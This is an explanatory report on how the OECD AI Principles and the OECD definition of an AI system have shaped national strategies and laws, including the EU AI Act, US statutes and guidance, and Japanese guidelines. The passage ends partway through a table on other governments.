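# How the OECD AI Principles have influenced national AI strategies and regulation

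## What the OECD AI Principles are and how a non-binding text can shape policy

The OECD AI Principles are ten short provisions on artificial intelligence (AI) that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in May 2019. Five set out values for everyone who builds or runs an AI system, and the other five recommend policies to governments. They were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. They have no legal force, so a government that signs up to them and then does nothing breaks no law. They can therefore affect national strategies and regulation only if officials and legislators choose to use them.

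The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation, founded in 1961 and based in Paris, with 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies. Much of its work is research, statistics and common standards, on subjects from corporate governance to tractor testing. Committees of government delegates draft the standards, and the OECD Council, where every member has a seat, adopts them. In its annual update on standard-setting, the OECD (2025) counted 270 legal instruments in force, the vast majority of them non-binding.

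The OECD Council issued the AI Principles in a Recommendation, which is not legally binding, rather than a Decision, which binds every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it. The notes accompanying the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe such a text as a political commitment and express an expectation that governments "will do their best" to carry it out. Governments that accept the Recommendation are called adherents, and they need not be OECD members. An adherent that ignores the text faces questions from other governments, but no court case or fine.

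### The ten principles

The values-based principles, numbered 1.1 to 1.5, are addressed mainly to "AI actors", the OECD's term for organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, from design to retirement.

- Principle 1.1, on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, concerns the purposes of AI, such as reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
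- Principle 1.2 asks AI actors to uphold human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy named in its heading, and to keep a capacity for human oversight.
- Principle 1.3 covers transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom its output harms should have enough information to challenge it.
- Principle 1.4 covers robustness, security and safety. A system should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in adverse conditions, without unreasonable risk.
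- Principle 1.5, on accountability, makes AI actors answerable for how their systems function. They should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risk at every phase of the system's life.

The OECD's (2024) report to its Council on the first five years of the Principles collects many examples of governments acting in line with them. For transparency, Helsinki and Amsterdam run open registers that track how they use algorithms. For robustness, Austria, Denmark, Germany, Japan, Lithuania and the United Kingdom have passed or amended laws on self-driving cars. For accountability, Canada requires federal institutions to complete and publish an impact assessment before using an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. The report lists the Canadian rule under robustness (principle 1.4), which then covered risk management, but the Council moved risk management to accountability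 (principle 1.5) nine days after the date on the report. These examples do not show whether the Principles prompted any of the measures.

The five recommendations to governments, numbered 2.1 to 2.5, are closer to the agenda of an economics or science ministry. Governments should consider long-term public investment in AI research and in open datasets. They should foster the infrastructure that AI needs, including data, computing power and connectivity. Their regulation should leave room for experiments in controlled settings, and they should review how existing rules apply to AI. They should train people and support workers whom AI displaces. The last recommendation, on international co-operation, includes work on common technical standards and on indicators that are comparable between countries.

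Almost every provision contains a qualifier. For example, AI actors should provide certain information "where feasible and useful", and governments should review their frameworks "as appropriate". These phrases help countries with very different legal systems accept the same text. They also make it hard to show that any adherent has failed to follow it, which matters once the OECD tries to monitor results.

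### How the committee made the text and revised it

The OECD began work on AI in 2016 with a forum on the technology's future, followed by a conference in 2017. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group to scope possible principles. The group had more than 50 members, from governments, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community, and it met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee then turned the group's final paper into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the Recommendation on 22 May.

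Two name changes can confuse readers of the documents. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), as it was called in 2019, is now the Digital Policy Committee. AIGO first referred to the temporary expert group of 2018 and 2019, according to the OECD's timeline, but since March 2022 it has referred to the Working Party on AI Governance. This working party is a permanent body of the committee and now handles most of the work on the Recommendation. A separate, informal network of experts, ONE AI, has advised the OECD since 2020.

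Forty-two governments signed the OECD AI Principles in 2019. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists them as the 36 countries that were then OECD members, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* reported at the time that the United States had signed and China had not. Within weeks, at their June 2019 summit in Osaka, leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD Recommendation. A government can therefore have endorsed much of the content through the G20 without taking on an adherent's commitment to the OECD.

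The OECD AI Principles probably have 48 adherents, one more than the OECD's overview page lists. The OECD's press release of May 2024 also gave 47, made up of the 38 OECD members, eight non-member countries and the European Union (OECD, 2024). But Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), which put the number of adherents from outside the OECD at ten. Adding those ten to the 38 members gives 48.

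The Council has revised the Recommendation twice. On 8 November 2023 it replaced the definition of an "AI system", partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate content. The wider revision of 3 May 2024 changed most of the values-based principles. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) compares the old and new wording line by line and identifies three new provisions, two on misinformation and the integrity of information and one on the ability to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. It also shows that risk management and traceability moved from the robustness principle to the accountability principle. The revisions kept the ten-part structure, so a national strategy based on the 2019 headings still fits the current text.

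### Three routes from Paris to national policy

The OECD attributes governments' implementation of its non-binding texts to the evidence behind its standards, their adoption by consensus, and the toolkits and periodic reviews that follow. But this is the OECD's account of its own success, and delegates agree most readily to what their governments already do or plan to do. A high rate of implementation may therefore partly reflect a text that required little change. It is more useful to examine the three ways the Recommendation could alter a national document, each of which can fail differently.

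One way the Recommendation can shape policy is by supplying wording for national laws. Anyone who drafts a law on AI has to define AI, which is difficult because a narrow definition misses new techniques and a broad one covers ordinary software. The Recommendation offers a definition that dozens of governments have already accepted, and legislators can copy it into a statute. If several countries do so, a company can expect the same product to count as an AI system in each of them. But a definition settles only what a law covers, so one country may impose heavy duties on those systems and another none. Drafters may also trim or rearrange the words, and a law that copied the 2019 definition keeps it until a legislature amends the law, even when the Council revises the original.

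The Principles can also give governments a ready-made set of headings. A ministry with a few months to produce a national AI strategy, or a set of guidelines for companies, needs headings that other departments and foreign partners will accept. It can arrange the text under the OECD's fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability, with or without naming the OECD. This approach is appealing because it demands little of a government. That is also its main defect, since officials can adopt "accountability" as a heading without naming an agency, a budget or a deadline. The OECD observed in 2024 that putting transparency into practice is complex despite broad agreement on its importance, and that adherents had mostly responded to the human rights principle with non-binding guidelines. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, also adopted a recommendation on the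 ethics of AI in 2021, and Saudi Arabia has accepted both texts. When a national code simply lists fairness and transparency, you can't tell from the headings alone which text the drafters used.

Repeated reporting influences governments over a longer period. Twice a year, the OECD invites national contact points, in 70 jurisdictions at the time of the 2024 report, to describe their AI policies in a structured survey that covers details such as budgets and target groups. The answers go into the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a public database that opened in February 2020. OECD staff and delegates use this material for periodic reports on implementation, which the committee approved in 2021 and 2023 and sent to the Council in 2024. The hope is that reporting will change behaviour, because officials who must describe their national strategy to colleagues from other countries have a reason to develop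 one and can borrow ideas from those colleagues' strategies.

However, the reporting relies on officials' accounts of their own governments' work, and an official can list an old programme under a new heading as easily as a new programme. Formal reports are also infrequent. The committee must next report to the Council by 2029, five years after the revision, and then at least once every ten years. If peer pressure has an effect, it more likely comes from the twice-yearly survey and the regular meetings of delegates than from these reports.

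Practical guidance supports all three routes, and some of it is addressed directly to companies rather than governments. In January 2026 the Digital Policy Committee and the OECD's Investment Committee approved guidance that sets out six steps for companies, from writing responsible conduct into their policies to providing a remedy for harm (OECD, 2026). The OECD hopes it will serve as a common reference point for risk management in different jurisdictions. Companies that already follow it would have reason to prefer national rules that match, though the guidance is too recent for anyone to have shown that this affects regulation.

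### Telling influence from likeness

Because these routes leave different evidence, claims about the Principles' influence should be sorted by how well they are supported. The strongest evidence is documented borrowing, where a national text copies OECD wording or cites the OECD, which anyone can check by comparing the two documents. Reported influence is weaker, because a government or the OECD asserts a link that isn't evident in the national text. Resemblance is the weakest, because the content is similar but there is no evidence of where it came from.

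One paragraph of the OECD's 2024 report to the Council has examples of both weaker grades, reported influence and resemblance. The OECD notes that Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their strategies integrate or draw on the Principles. This is reported influence, and it could count as documented borrowing if the strategies themselves cite the Principles. The OECD also compares national strategies in general with the Principles and finds that most share themes such as inclusive growth, human-centred values and investment in research. This is resemblance, because themes this broad would probably appear in most AI strategies whether or not the people who wrote them had read the Recommendation.

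Another problem with mapping is that a national policy's apparent match with a given principle depends partly on how the OECD divides topics among the principles. Giardini and Fritz sorted 74 types of regulatory requirement, found in AI rules around the world, under the five values-based principles. After the OECD moved risk management to the accountability principle in May 2024, they re-sorted the same requirements. The share under accountability rose to 32 per cent, with the largest increases in Canada and the United States, although no country had changed its rules.

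The grades measure the strength of the evidence for influence, not the size of the effect. A copied definition may not change how companies behave, while a conversation between delegates in Paris may reshape a bill without leaving any trace in its text. Even an explicit citation proves only that the drafters knew the OECD text, since they might have written much the same provision without it.

Dates can rule out some claims about the Principles' influence. Canada, China and Finland all published national AI strategies in 2017, a year before the OECD's expert group first met, so the Principles did not influence those strategies. The strategies may instead have influenced the Principles, because the OECD's preparatory research included a survey of what governments were already doing about AI. By January 2024, 41 adherents had a strategy. Most of the growth in the number of strategies came after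 the Principles, but it also came during a boom in AI that would have pushed governments to act anyway. Among its examples of action on transparency, the OECD also lists a French law that requires openness about the algorithms government uses, but that law dates from 2016, three years before the Principles.

Borrowing also continued in both directions after 2019. When the OECD proposed adding privacy to the heading of principle 1.2 in 2024, it said this was partly to align the text with priorities in the European Union's proposed AI Act. It also proposed a simpler description of an AI system's lifecycle, noting that the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology already used one. On these two points, similarities between the current Principles and European or American rules are evidence of influence on the OECD.

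## How the OECD definition of an AI system entered laws

Legal definitions are the clearest evidence of the OECD's influence, since several lawmakers have copied its definition of an "AI system". However, they worked from two different versions, and most made changes that affect which software their laws cover.

### The 2019 and 2023 definitions

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a "machine-based system" that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" influencing "real or virtual environments" in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". It added that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. The definition does not require a system to learn from data, so it covers a good deal of ordinary software.

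The OECD Council replaced almost every phrase of the definition in November 2023. The OECD gives brief reasons in its notes on the Recommendation, and it published a longer explanatory memorandum in 2024. *What is AI?*, an OECD post on the memorandum's main points, provides most of the detail on five changes.

- "Explicit or implicit objectives" replaced "human-defined objectives". Developers can write a goal into a system directly, but a goal can also be implicit in rules or in training data. A driving system with a rule to stop at red lights contains no instruction to avoid accidents, although its designer wanted exactly that. A language model can absorb aims from the text it imitates, and its developers may not know what those aims are.
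- The verb "infers" replaced "make", so that a system now infers from its input how to generate outputs. Inference usually means the step in which a finished system turns an input into an output. The memorandum stretches the phrase to cover the building phase as well, when training produces a model from data. Input can also take the form of knowledge, rules or code that people supply.
- "Content" joined the list of outputs, to put generative AI beyond doubt.
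- "Physical" replaced "real", for clarity and to match the wording of other international processes.
- "Adaptiveness after deployment" joined autonomy as a way in which AI systems differ. A speech recogniser that adjusts to one person's voice is adaptive in this sense. Regulators care about this because a safety test before release may no longer hold once the system has changed.

The post acknowledges that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software. It describes the definition as covering both simple and complex systems, and says governments may need extra criteria to narrow it for a particular use.

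### The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses the 2023 version of the definition. So does a treaty on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | Council of Europe convention, Article 2 |
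|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| What the system does | "make" outputs | "infers" how to generate outputs | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds content | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 | "may influence" instead of "can influence" |
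| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | As OECD 2019 | As OECD 2023 |
| Adaptiveness | Absent | Systems also vary in adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | As OECD 2023 |

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the clearest documented case of borrowing from the OECD definition. The Council of Europe (2024) changed "can" to "may" and little else. In the explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) describes the definition as "drawn from" the OECD's revision of 8 November 2023, and says it used that text because of the quality of the OECD's work and to harmonise terminology between countries. The convention would make the OECD's wording binding international law, but no state had ratified it when Stoyanova analysed it in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

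The AI Act also counts as documented borrowing, but only because it copies the OECD's wording. The text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page shares 30 consecutive words with the OECD's 2023 definition. The Act's preamble does not name the OECD; *Recital 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu refers only to close alignment with "international organisations working on AI".

EU legislators kept the OECD's 2019 phrase on autonomy, which the OECD had just dropped, and moved it from a closing remark into the definition itself. The OECD treats autonomy as something that varies between AI systems, while the AI Act requires it for a system to count as AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat some independence from human control as necessary, but adaptiveness as optional because the Act says only that a system "may"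 exhibit it.

European drafting probably also helped to shape the OECD definition that EU legislators later copied. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it took the phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives" from the OECD's 2019 text. But it also referred to software that can "generate outputs such as content", and the OECD had no such wording until it revised its definition in 2023. The OECD made that revision ahead of the five-year review, partly to help align drafts under way in the EU and Japan. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported at the time that the EU was expected to adopt the new text. The match between the EU and OECD definitions is strong evidence of co-ordination, but much weaker evidence that the OECD changed what the EU would otherwise have regulated.

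### Two definitions in United States law

The US Congress wrote its first general definition of AI before the OECD had one. Section 238 of the defence authorisation act for the 2019 financial year lists five alternative definitions, and a system needs to meet only one of them to count as AI. One covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", and another covers systems designed to think or act like a human.

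In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress copied the first sentence of the OECD's 2019 definition almost word for word (15 U.S.C. 9401). It left out the OECD's sentence on autonomy and added that an AI system perceives an environment, abstracts its perceptions into a model, and uses the model to formulate options.

These steps also came from the OECD, whose expert group had used them in a longer description published in 2019. The group allowed for models built by hand or by machine. Congress kept only analysis "in an automated manner", which on a plain reading makes the American definition narrower than the OECD description. The American definition doesn't mention the OECD, but the borrowing is well documented.

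Presidents of both parties then reused the statute's definition. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 cited the statute and repeated its wording, nine days before the OECD replaced the text Congress had relied on. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Three days later, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a new order gave AI "the meaning set forth in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)". Custis, Walker and colleagues, in the Aspen Digital collection *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), count six executive orders from 2023 to 2025 that use the definition. The definition therefore survived a change of government that ended most of the surrounding policy. These orders borrow from the OECD only indirectly, since they refer to Congress's definition and give no sign that their drafters consulted the OECD.

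Because Congress has not updated the statute, the orders use the 2019 wording, which omits generated content and adaptiveness. Nathan Walker, who wrote the collection's entry on the statute, thinks the statute covers generative AI because such systems work by prediction, but still wants Congress to adopt the newer wording.

The OECD-derived definition matters less where American policy concerns the most powerful models, because it doesn't distinguish them from simpler systems such as spam filters. Biden's order used a separate category for these models, the "dual-use foundation model", which must have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the category "covered frontier model", a label that the director of the National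 Security Agency applies after classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. The order doesn't define AI or cite the statute.

The defence-act definition is also still in use. Congress used it again in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, and the White House budget office used it in M-25-21, its 2025 memorandum on how federal agencies should use AI. The same administration was working with both definitions that year. Walker calls these references to the defence-act definition incorrect. But a budget office that carries out the 2022 statute has a good reason to use that statute's definition, so the inconsistency seems to come from Congress.

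### Colorado, Korea and the lists of adopters

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 requires developers and users of certain AI systems to guard against discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Its definition includes the OECD's explicit or implicit objectives, the verb "infers", the four outputs (in alphabetical order) and the physical or virtual environments, but omits autonomy and adaptiveness. The borrowing from the 2023 text is documented, but the route is uncertain. Rumman Chowdhury, in the Colorado entry of the collection by Custis and colleagues, writes that the definition appears to derive from the EU's draft and a risk framework from the US standards institute, NIST. Colorado's legislators may therefore have taken the wording from those documents without consulting the OECD Recommendation.

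The Colorado definition has barely been tested. Legislators postponed the law's start after complaints from industry, and no court had interpreted the definition when the collection appeared in 2026. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump objected that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to produce false results. His objection concerned the duties in the law, and agreement on what counts as AI did not prevent it.

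Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines both artificial intelligence and an AI system. It defines artificial intelligence as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgement, which is closer to the American defence act than to the OECD. Its definition of an AI system follows the OECD closely: a system with varying levels of autonomy and adaptability that, for a given objective, infers predictions, recommendations and decisions that affect real and virtual environments. "Infers" and adaptability match the OECD's 2023 text, while "real" and the omission of content from the list of outputs match the 2019 text. The definition shares so many elements with the OECD's, in the same arrangement, that it was very likely borrowed, although comparing texts across languages is less exact than comparing two English texts.

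Published lists of adopters are less reliable than the statutes. Christine Custis's entry in the Aspen collection lists the EU AI Act as using the 2019 definition, although most of the wording of the Act's definition dates from 2023. The entry also lists Canada's directive on automated decisions, but the Canadian definition it quotes, which covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers", shares no distinctive phrase with the OECD's. The OECD reports that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definition and its description of the AI lifecycle. The legal texts confirm that the first three use the definition. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics provides weaker support for the claim about the United Nations, because it describes AI systems mainly in its own terms and comes closest to the OECD's in a sentence on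 autonomy.

### Does the same wording cover the same software?

The wording that the AI Act shares with the OECD definition helps determine which software the Act regulates. For example, a welfare office might use software that follows rules written entirely by officials, approving a payment if the applicant's income is below a set limit and they have lived in the country for a year. A bank might use a credit-scoring model trained on past loans to estimate how likely each applicant is to default. The Act lists both benefit eligibility and credit scoring among its high-risk uses, but its heavy duties apply only if the software meets the definition of an AI system.

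Both programs probably count as AI systems under the OECD's 2019 definition, because each runs on a machine, serves objectives that people chose, and produces predictions or decisions that affect applicants. The American statute copied that definition but probably excludes the welfare program, because officials wrote the program's model of eligibility themselves instead of generating it through automated analysis.

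The 2023 text clearly covers the credit model, which learned from data how to score applicants. The welfare program is a borderline case because software that applies a fixed rule does not infer anything in the ordinary sense of the word. But in its explanation of the text, the OECD accepts human-written rules as a form of input and classifies rule-based systems as a branch of AI, so an official who wanted to include the program could cite that explanation.

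By contrast, Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission approved draft guidelines on this point in February 2025 and adopted them that July. They do not mention either program, but they class fixed rules without machine learning or logical inference as "basic data processing", which would put the welfare program outside the Act. However, the Commission counts expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge encoded by specialists, as AI. Moving the welfare program's rules into software with an inference engine might therefore bring it under the Act, even if its decisions stayed the same.

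The credit model is hard to classify too. The guidelines treat systems trained on labelled examples, such as fraud detectors, as AI, and a neural network for credit scoring would fit that description. But many lenders use logistic regression, a statistical method that is decades old. The guidelines mention "linear or logistic regression methods" in a passage on software outside the definition, and suggest that long-established use is a sign of basic data processing. The passage is badly drafted and could exclude either regression models themselves or only software that speeds up or approximates them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

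These results support a common objection to the OECD's approach, that countries sharing a vague text end up with equally vague definitions. Margaret Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher who wrote the collection's entry on the 2023 definition, argues that the revision made this problem worse. She finds "implicit objectives" obscure and "infers" misleading, because in everyday language the word implies thought. She adds that the technical meaning of "infers" excludes rule-based programs that people have long called AI, while the definition as a whole covers conventional weather forecasting, which few people would call AI.

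There are three incompatible readings of how the definition applies to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. The OECD's post uses it as an example of AI that reasons with knowledge from human engineers. Mitchell agrees that people call Deep Blue AI, but does not think it "infers". The Commission's guidelines place a chess program outside the AI Act if it searches through possible moves and scores positions with hand-written rules, which is broadly how Deep Blue worked.

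Defenders of a common definition can reply that it was never meant to set the scope of every law. The OECD expects governments to add criteria, and the Council of Europe's drafters valued shared terminology because it helps countries apply different instruments consistently. Industry seems to agree, as Walker notes that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, recommends the OECD definition to lawmakers. But Mitchell knows of no practitioners who use it in their own work, which suggests its value is mainly legal.

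The reply is convincing for systems that clearly fit the definition, such as a neural network for credit scoring, which would probably count as AI under EU, Colorado and South Korean law. A shared text also makes disagreements easier to find. The difference between the OECD and the EU on hand-written rules can be traced to one recital and a few paragraphs of guidance, whereas the defence-act definition would have to be compared from scratch. But supporters present easier trade and compliance as an aim, and have not measured how much the shared wording helps.

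For simpler software, convergence depends on whether governments also interpret the shared definition in the same way. The Council of Europe's explanatory report partly addresses this by contrasting AI with software that follows purely human-made rules, in language very close to the AI Act's recital. It also lets countries specify the definition further in national law, provided they do not limit its scope. A country that excluded trained credit models merely because they use an old statistical method might struggle to meet that condition.

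## How the Principles entered US guidance, Japanese guidelines and other national policies

Governments can also bring the values-based principles into national policy. Drafters seldom copy whole sentences from them, so the best evidence of influence is usually an explicit citation. The United States has cited the OECD in some of its AI guidance but not in other documents on much the same subjects.

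### An American memorandum that never names the OECD

The United States approved the Principles when the OECD adopted them. *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (Alexander, 2019), written for the Commerce Department, describes the agreement as the first significant step in a global approach to trustworthy AI.

Eighteen months later the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major federal rules, told agencies how to approach regulating AI in the private sector. Its memorandum M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), sets out ten principles but does not mention the OECD, even in its footnotes and appendices. It uses the definition of AI from the defence act, as Congress had not yet enacted the definition it copied from the OECD.

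Four of the ten principles in OMB's memorandum have close counterparts in the OECD's 2019 text: fairness and non-discrimination, disclosure and transparency, safety and security, and risk management. A fifth, flexibility, is similar to the OECD's advice to leave room for experiments. The other five are public trust, public participation, scientific integrity, benefits and costs, and co-ordination between agencies. Most of these come from American administrative law, and OMB cites executive orders of 1993 and 2011 for them. The memorandum has no separate principle for accountability, although the OECD text does.

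OMB said its principles reflected "longstanding Federal regulatory principles" and Executive Order 13859, which President Trump signed in February 2019, three months before the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation. American officials could have known the OECD's draft by then, and OMB's heading, "Principles for the Stewardship of AI Applications", echoes the OECD's phrase "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". But one shared word is weak evidence that the OECD influenced OMB's list.

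The memorandum refers to the OECD Principles only indirectly, at the end of a passage on international co-operation, where OMB advised agencies to consider "existing international frameworks to which the United States has committed itself". The Principles fit that description, but an agency could follow the advice without reading them. OMB also required agencies to submit plans by May 2021, using a template with fields for statutes, data collection, uses of AI, regulatory barriers and planned rules, but none for international commitments.

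The two texts also differ in purpose. The OECD addresses its values mainly to those who build and run AI, whereas OMB addressed regulators and wanted them to hesitate before regulating. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model unfairly turns down some applicants. Under the OECD's transparency principle, those applicants should have enough information to challenge the result. Under M-21-06, a regulator would first ask whether the model discriminates less than the loan officers it replaced, whether existing law already covers the problem, and whether the benefits of a new rule would justify its costs. The memorandum's presumption is that regulations should permit AI applications that reduce risk overall.

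These positions can coexist, since the OECD also asks governments to support innovation, but they place the burden of proof differently. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the memorandum reasoned and nuanced but warned about its long-term effect on AI regulation.

### The standards institute borrows openly

NIST, the US standards institute, used the OECD's work much more directly. In the same 2020 act that copied the OECD definition, Congress told NIST to write a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) cites the OECD for its definition of an AI system, its term for the people involved and its picture of the AI lifecycle.

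NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 text and an international technical standard. It changed "human-defined objectives" to "objectives", ten months before the OECD did the same. It also took the term "AI actors" and its explanation from the OECD. For the AI lifecycle, NIST used a 2022 OECD classification that describes AI systems along five dimensions, including the data they take in, the model, and their effects on people and the planet. NIST broadened the dimension on context and gave more prominence to testing and validation at every stage of the lifecycle.

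The borrowing is documented and covers more than headings. A company that uses the framework to work out who is responsible for a system at each stage is using a modified OECD scheme.

Much of the rest of NIST's framework comes from other sources. NIST built the framework's practical core around four functions of its own (govern, map, measure and manage) and took its definitions of safety, reliability and robustness from international technical standards. The OECD text could not have supplied that core because it contains no comparable procedure for measuring or ranking risks.

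Ideas also seem to have moved from NIST to the OECD. NIST's safety advice includes being able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its expected behaviour, and the OECD added a similar provision to the Principles in May 2024. The OECD also cited NIST's AI lifecycle when it proposed simplifying its own.

### Citation without much force, and force without citation

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. The Blueprint cites the OECD Recommendation and notes that the United States adopted it. OSTP presented the Blueprint as consistent with the Recommendation, which is a weaker claim than saying it was derived from the Recommendation. One of the Blueprint's five protections, the option of a human alternative to an automated system, has no direct equivalent in the OECD's 2019 principles. The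 citation had little legal effect because OSTP's *About this document* describes the Blueprint as non-binding and not US government policy.

By contrast, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) imposed duties on federal agencies. When an AI system affected people's rights, agencies had to test it for discrimination, tell people about decisions against them and, where practicable, offer an appeal to a human. These duties would put several OECD principles into practice. But OMB based the memorandum on two American statutes and President Biden's executive order, and again used the defence-act definition, so the similarity is not evidence that it drew on the OECD text.

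OMB replaced that memorandum in 2025 with M-25-21, which also carries out domestic statutes. The binding instructions to agencies have mainly American sources, and the clearest borrowing from the OECD is in a voluntary framework, so American guidance doesn't show a steady growth in OECD influence.

### Washington criticises the OECD

In July 2025 the Trump administration became openly critical of international work on AI. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) names the OECD alongside the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and other bodies that have proposed AI frameworks. It says too many of these efforts have favoured "burdensome regulations", promoted vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or come under the influence of Chinese companies.

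The plan does not specify which complaint applies to which body. The one about China fits the OECD poorly, since China is neither a member nor an adherent, and the one about regulation is hard to apply to the Principles, which are non-binding and full of qualifiers. The plan tells the State and Commerce departments to use American influence in international bodies to argue for rules that promote innovation, and it does not call for leaving the OECD. That September Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The OECD Principles do not involve such control, so the United States could reject it and remain an adherent.

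The plan instructs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the risk framework. Fourteen months earlier, the OECD Council, on which the United States sits, had added a reference to misinformation to the Principles. If NIST does so, its framework will move away from the current OECD text on misinformation while still using the OECD's vocabulary.

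The plan proposes investment in basic research, better scientific datasets, wider access to computing power, regulatory sandboxes (controlled settings for trying out new products) and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI. These proposals have counterparts in the first four of the OECD's five recommendations to governments, but the resemblance alone does not show that the OECD influenced the plan.

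### Japan was a source before it was a user

Japan proposed principles for AI development before the OECD began its own work on AI. The Japanese communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented them at a meeting of G7 technology ministers in Takamatsu in April 2016 and asked the other governments to discuss them. The OECD held its first forum on AI that November, and Japan's communications ministry supported the OECD's 2017 conference in Paris.

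In July 2017 an expert panel under the ministry published its *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*. The panel proposed nine principles: collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, assistance to users, and accountability. It intended them as non-binding guidance and offered them for discussion at the G7 and the OECD.

Transparency, safety, security and accountability, all on Japan's earlier list, appear in the OECD's 2019 headings. Japan's list also included controllability, the ability of people to keep a system in check, which resembles the OECD's 2024 provision on overriding and shutting down systems. Japan probably influenced the Principles, given the dates and intended audience of its list, but how much is uncertain because similar lists were already circulating. For example, the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute,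 an American non-profit, published in early 2017, also covered safety, transparency, privacy and human control.

The Japanese government adopted its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* on 29 March 2019, two weeks after the OECD committee approved its draft and eight weeks before the Council adopted it. The Social Principles cover human-centred values, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation and, under a single heading, fairness, accountability and transparency. Japan was working on both texts in the same months, so it makes little sense to treat either as the source of the other. In June Japan chaired the G20 summit that welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text, which gave that text a wider audience than Japan's own.

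The OECD's influence is clearer in Japan's later guidance. In April 2024 the communications and economy ministries merged three earlier sets of guidelines into the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which list the OECD Principles among the international texts they take into account. This citation documents borrowing from the OECD, but the structure comes from Japan's seven principles of 2019, with the combined heading split into three and safety added to make ten. The ten still include fair competition, which is not one of the OECD's values. A revision in March 2025 kept the same ten.

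Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, is further from the OECD text. It defines AI-related technology by its ability to substitute for human cognition, inference and judgement, rather than by the OECD's list of outputs and environments. It sets no fines for companies that misuse AI. The Act requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms, which can include the OECD Principles, though it does not name them. Japan's parliament, like the US Congress, knew the OECD's work well but left officials to make much of the connection to it.

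### Seven other governments

Other countries had less influence on the drafting, so a citation in their documents is better evidence that ideas moved from the OECD to national policy. The table covers general strategies and principles but not definitions in statutes.

| Country | Document | Link to the OECD Principles | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | National AI strategy, 2019 | Korea told the OECD that its strategy draws on or integrates them | Reported influence |
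| Italy | AI programme for 2022–2024 | Italy told the OECD the same | Reported influence |
| Türkiye | National AI strategy for 2021–2025 | Türkiye told the OECD the same, but the strategy's list of principles is closer to UNESCO's | Reported influence |
| Lithuania | National AI strategy, April 2019 | Lithuania told the OECD the same, but the strategy came out before the Council adopted the Principles | Reported influence, weakened by the date |
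| United Kingdom | White paper on AI regulation, 2023 | Five principles that the government presents as building on the OECD's | Documented borrowing |
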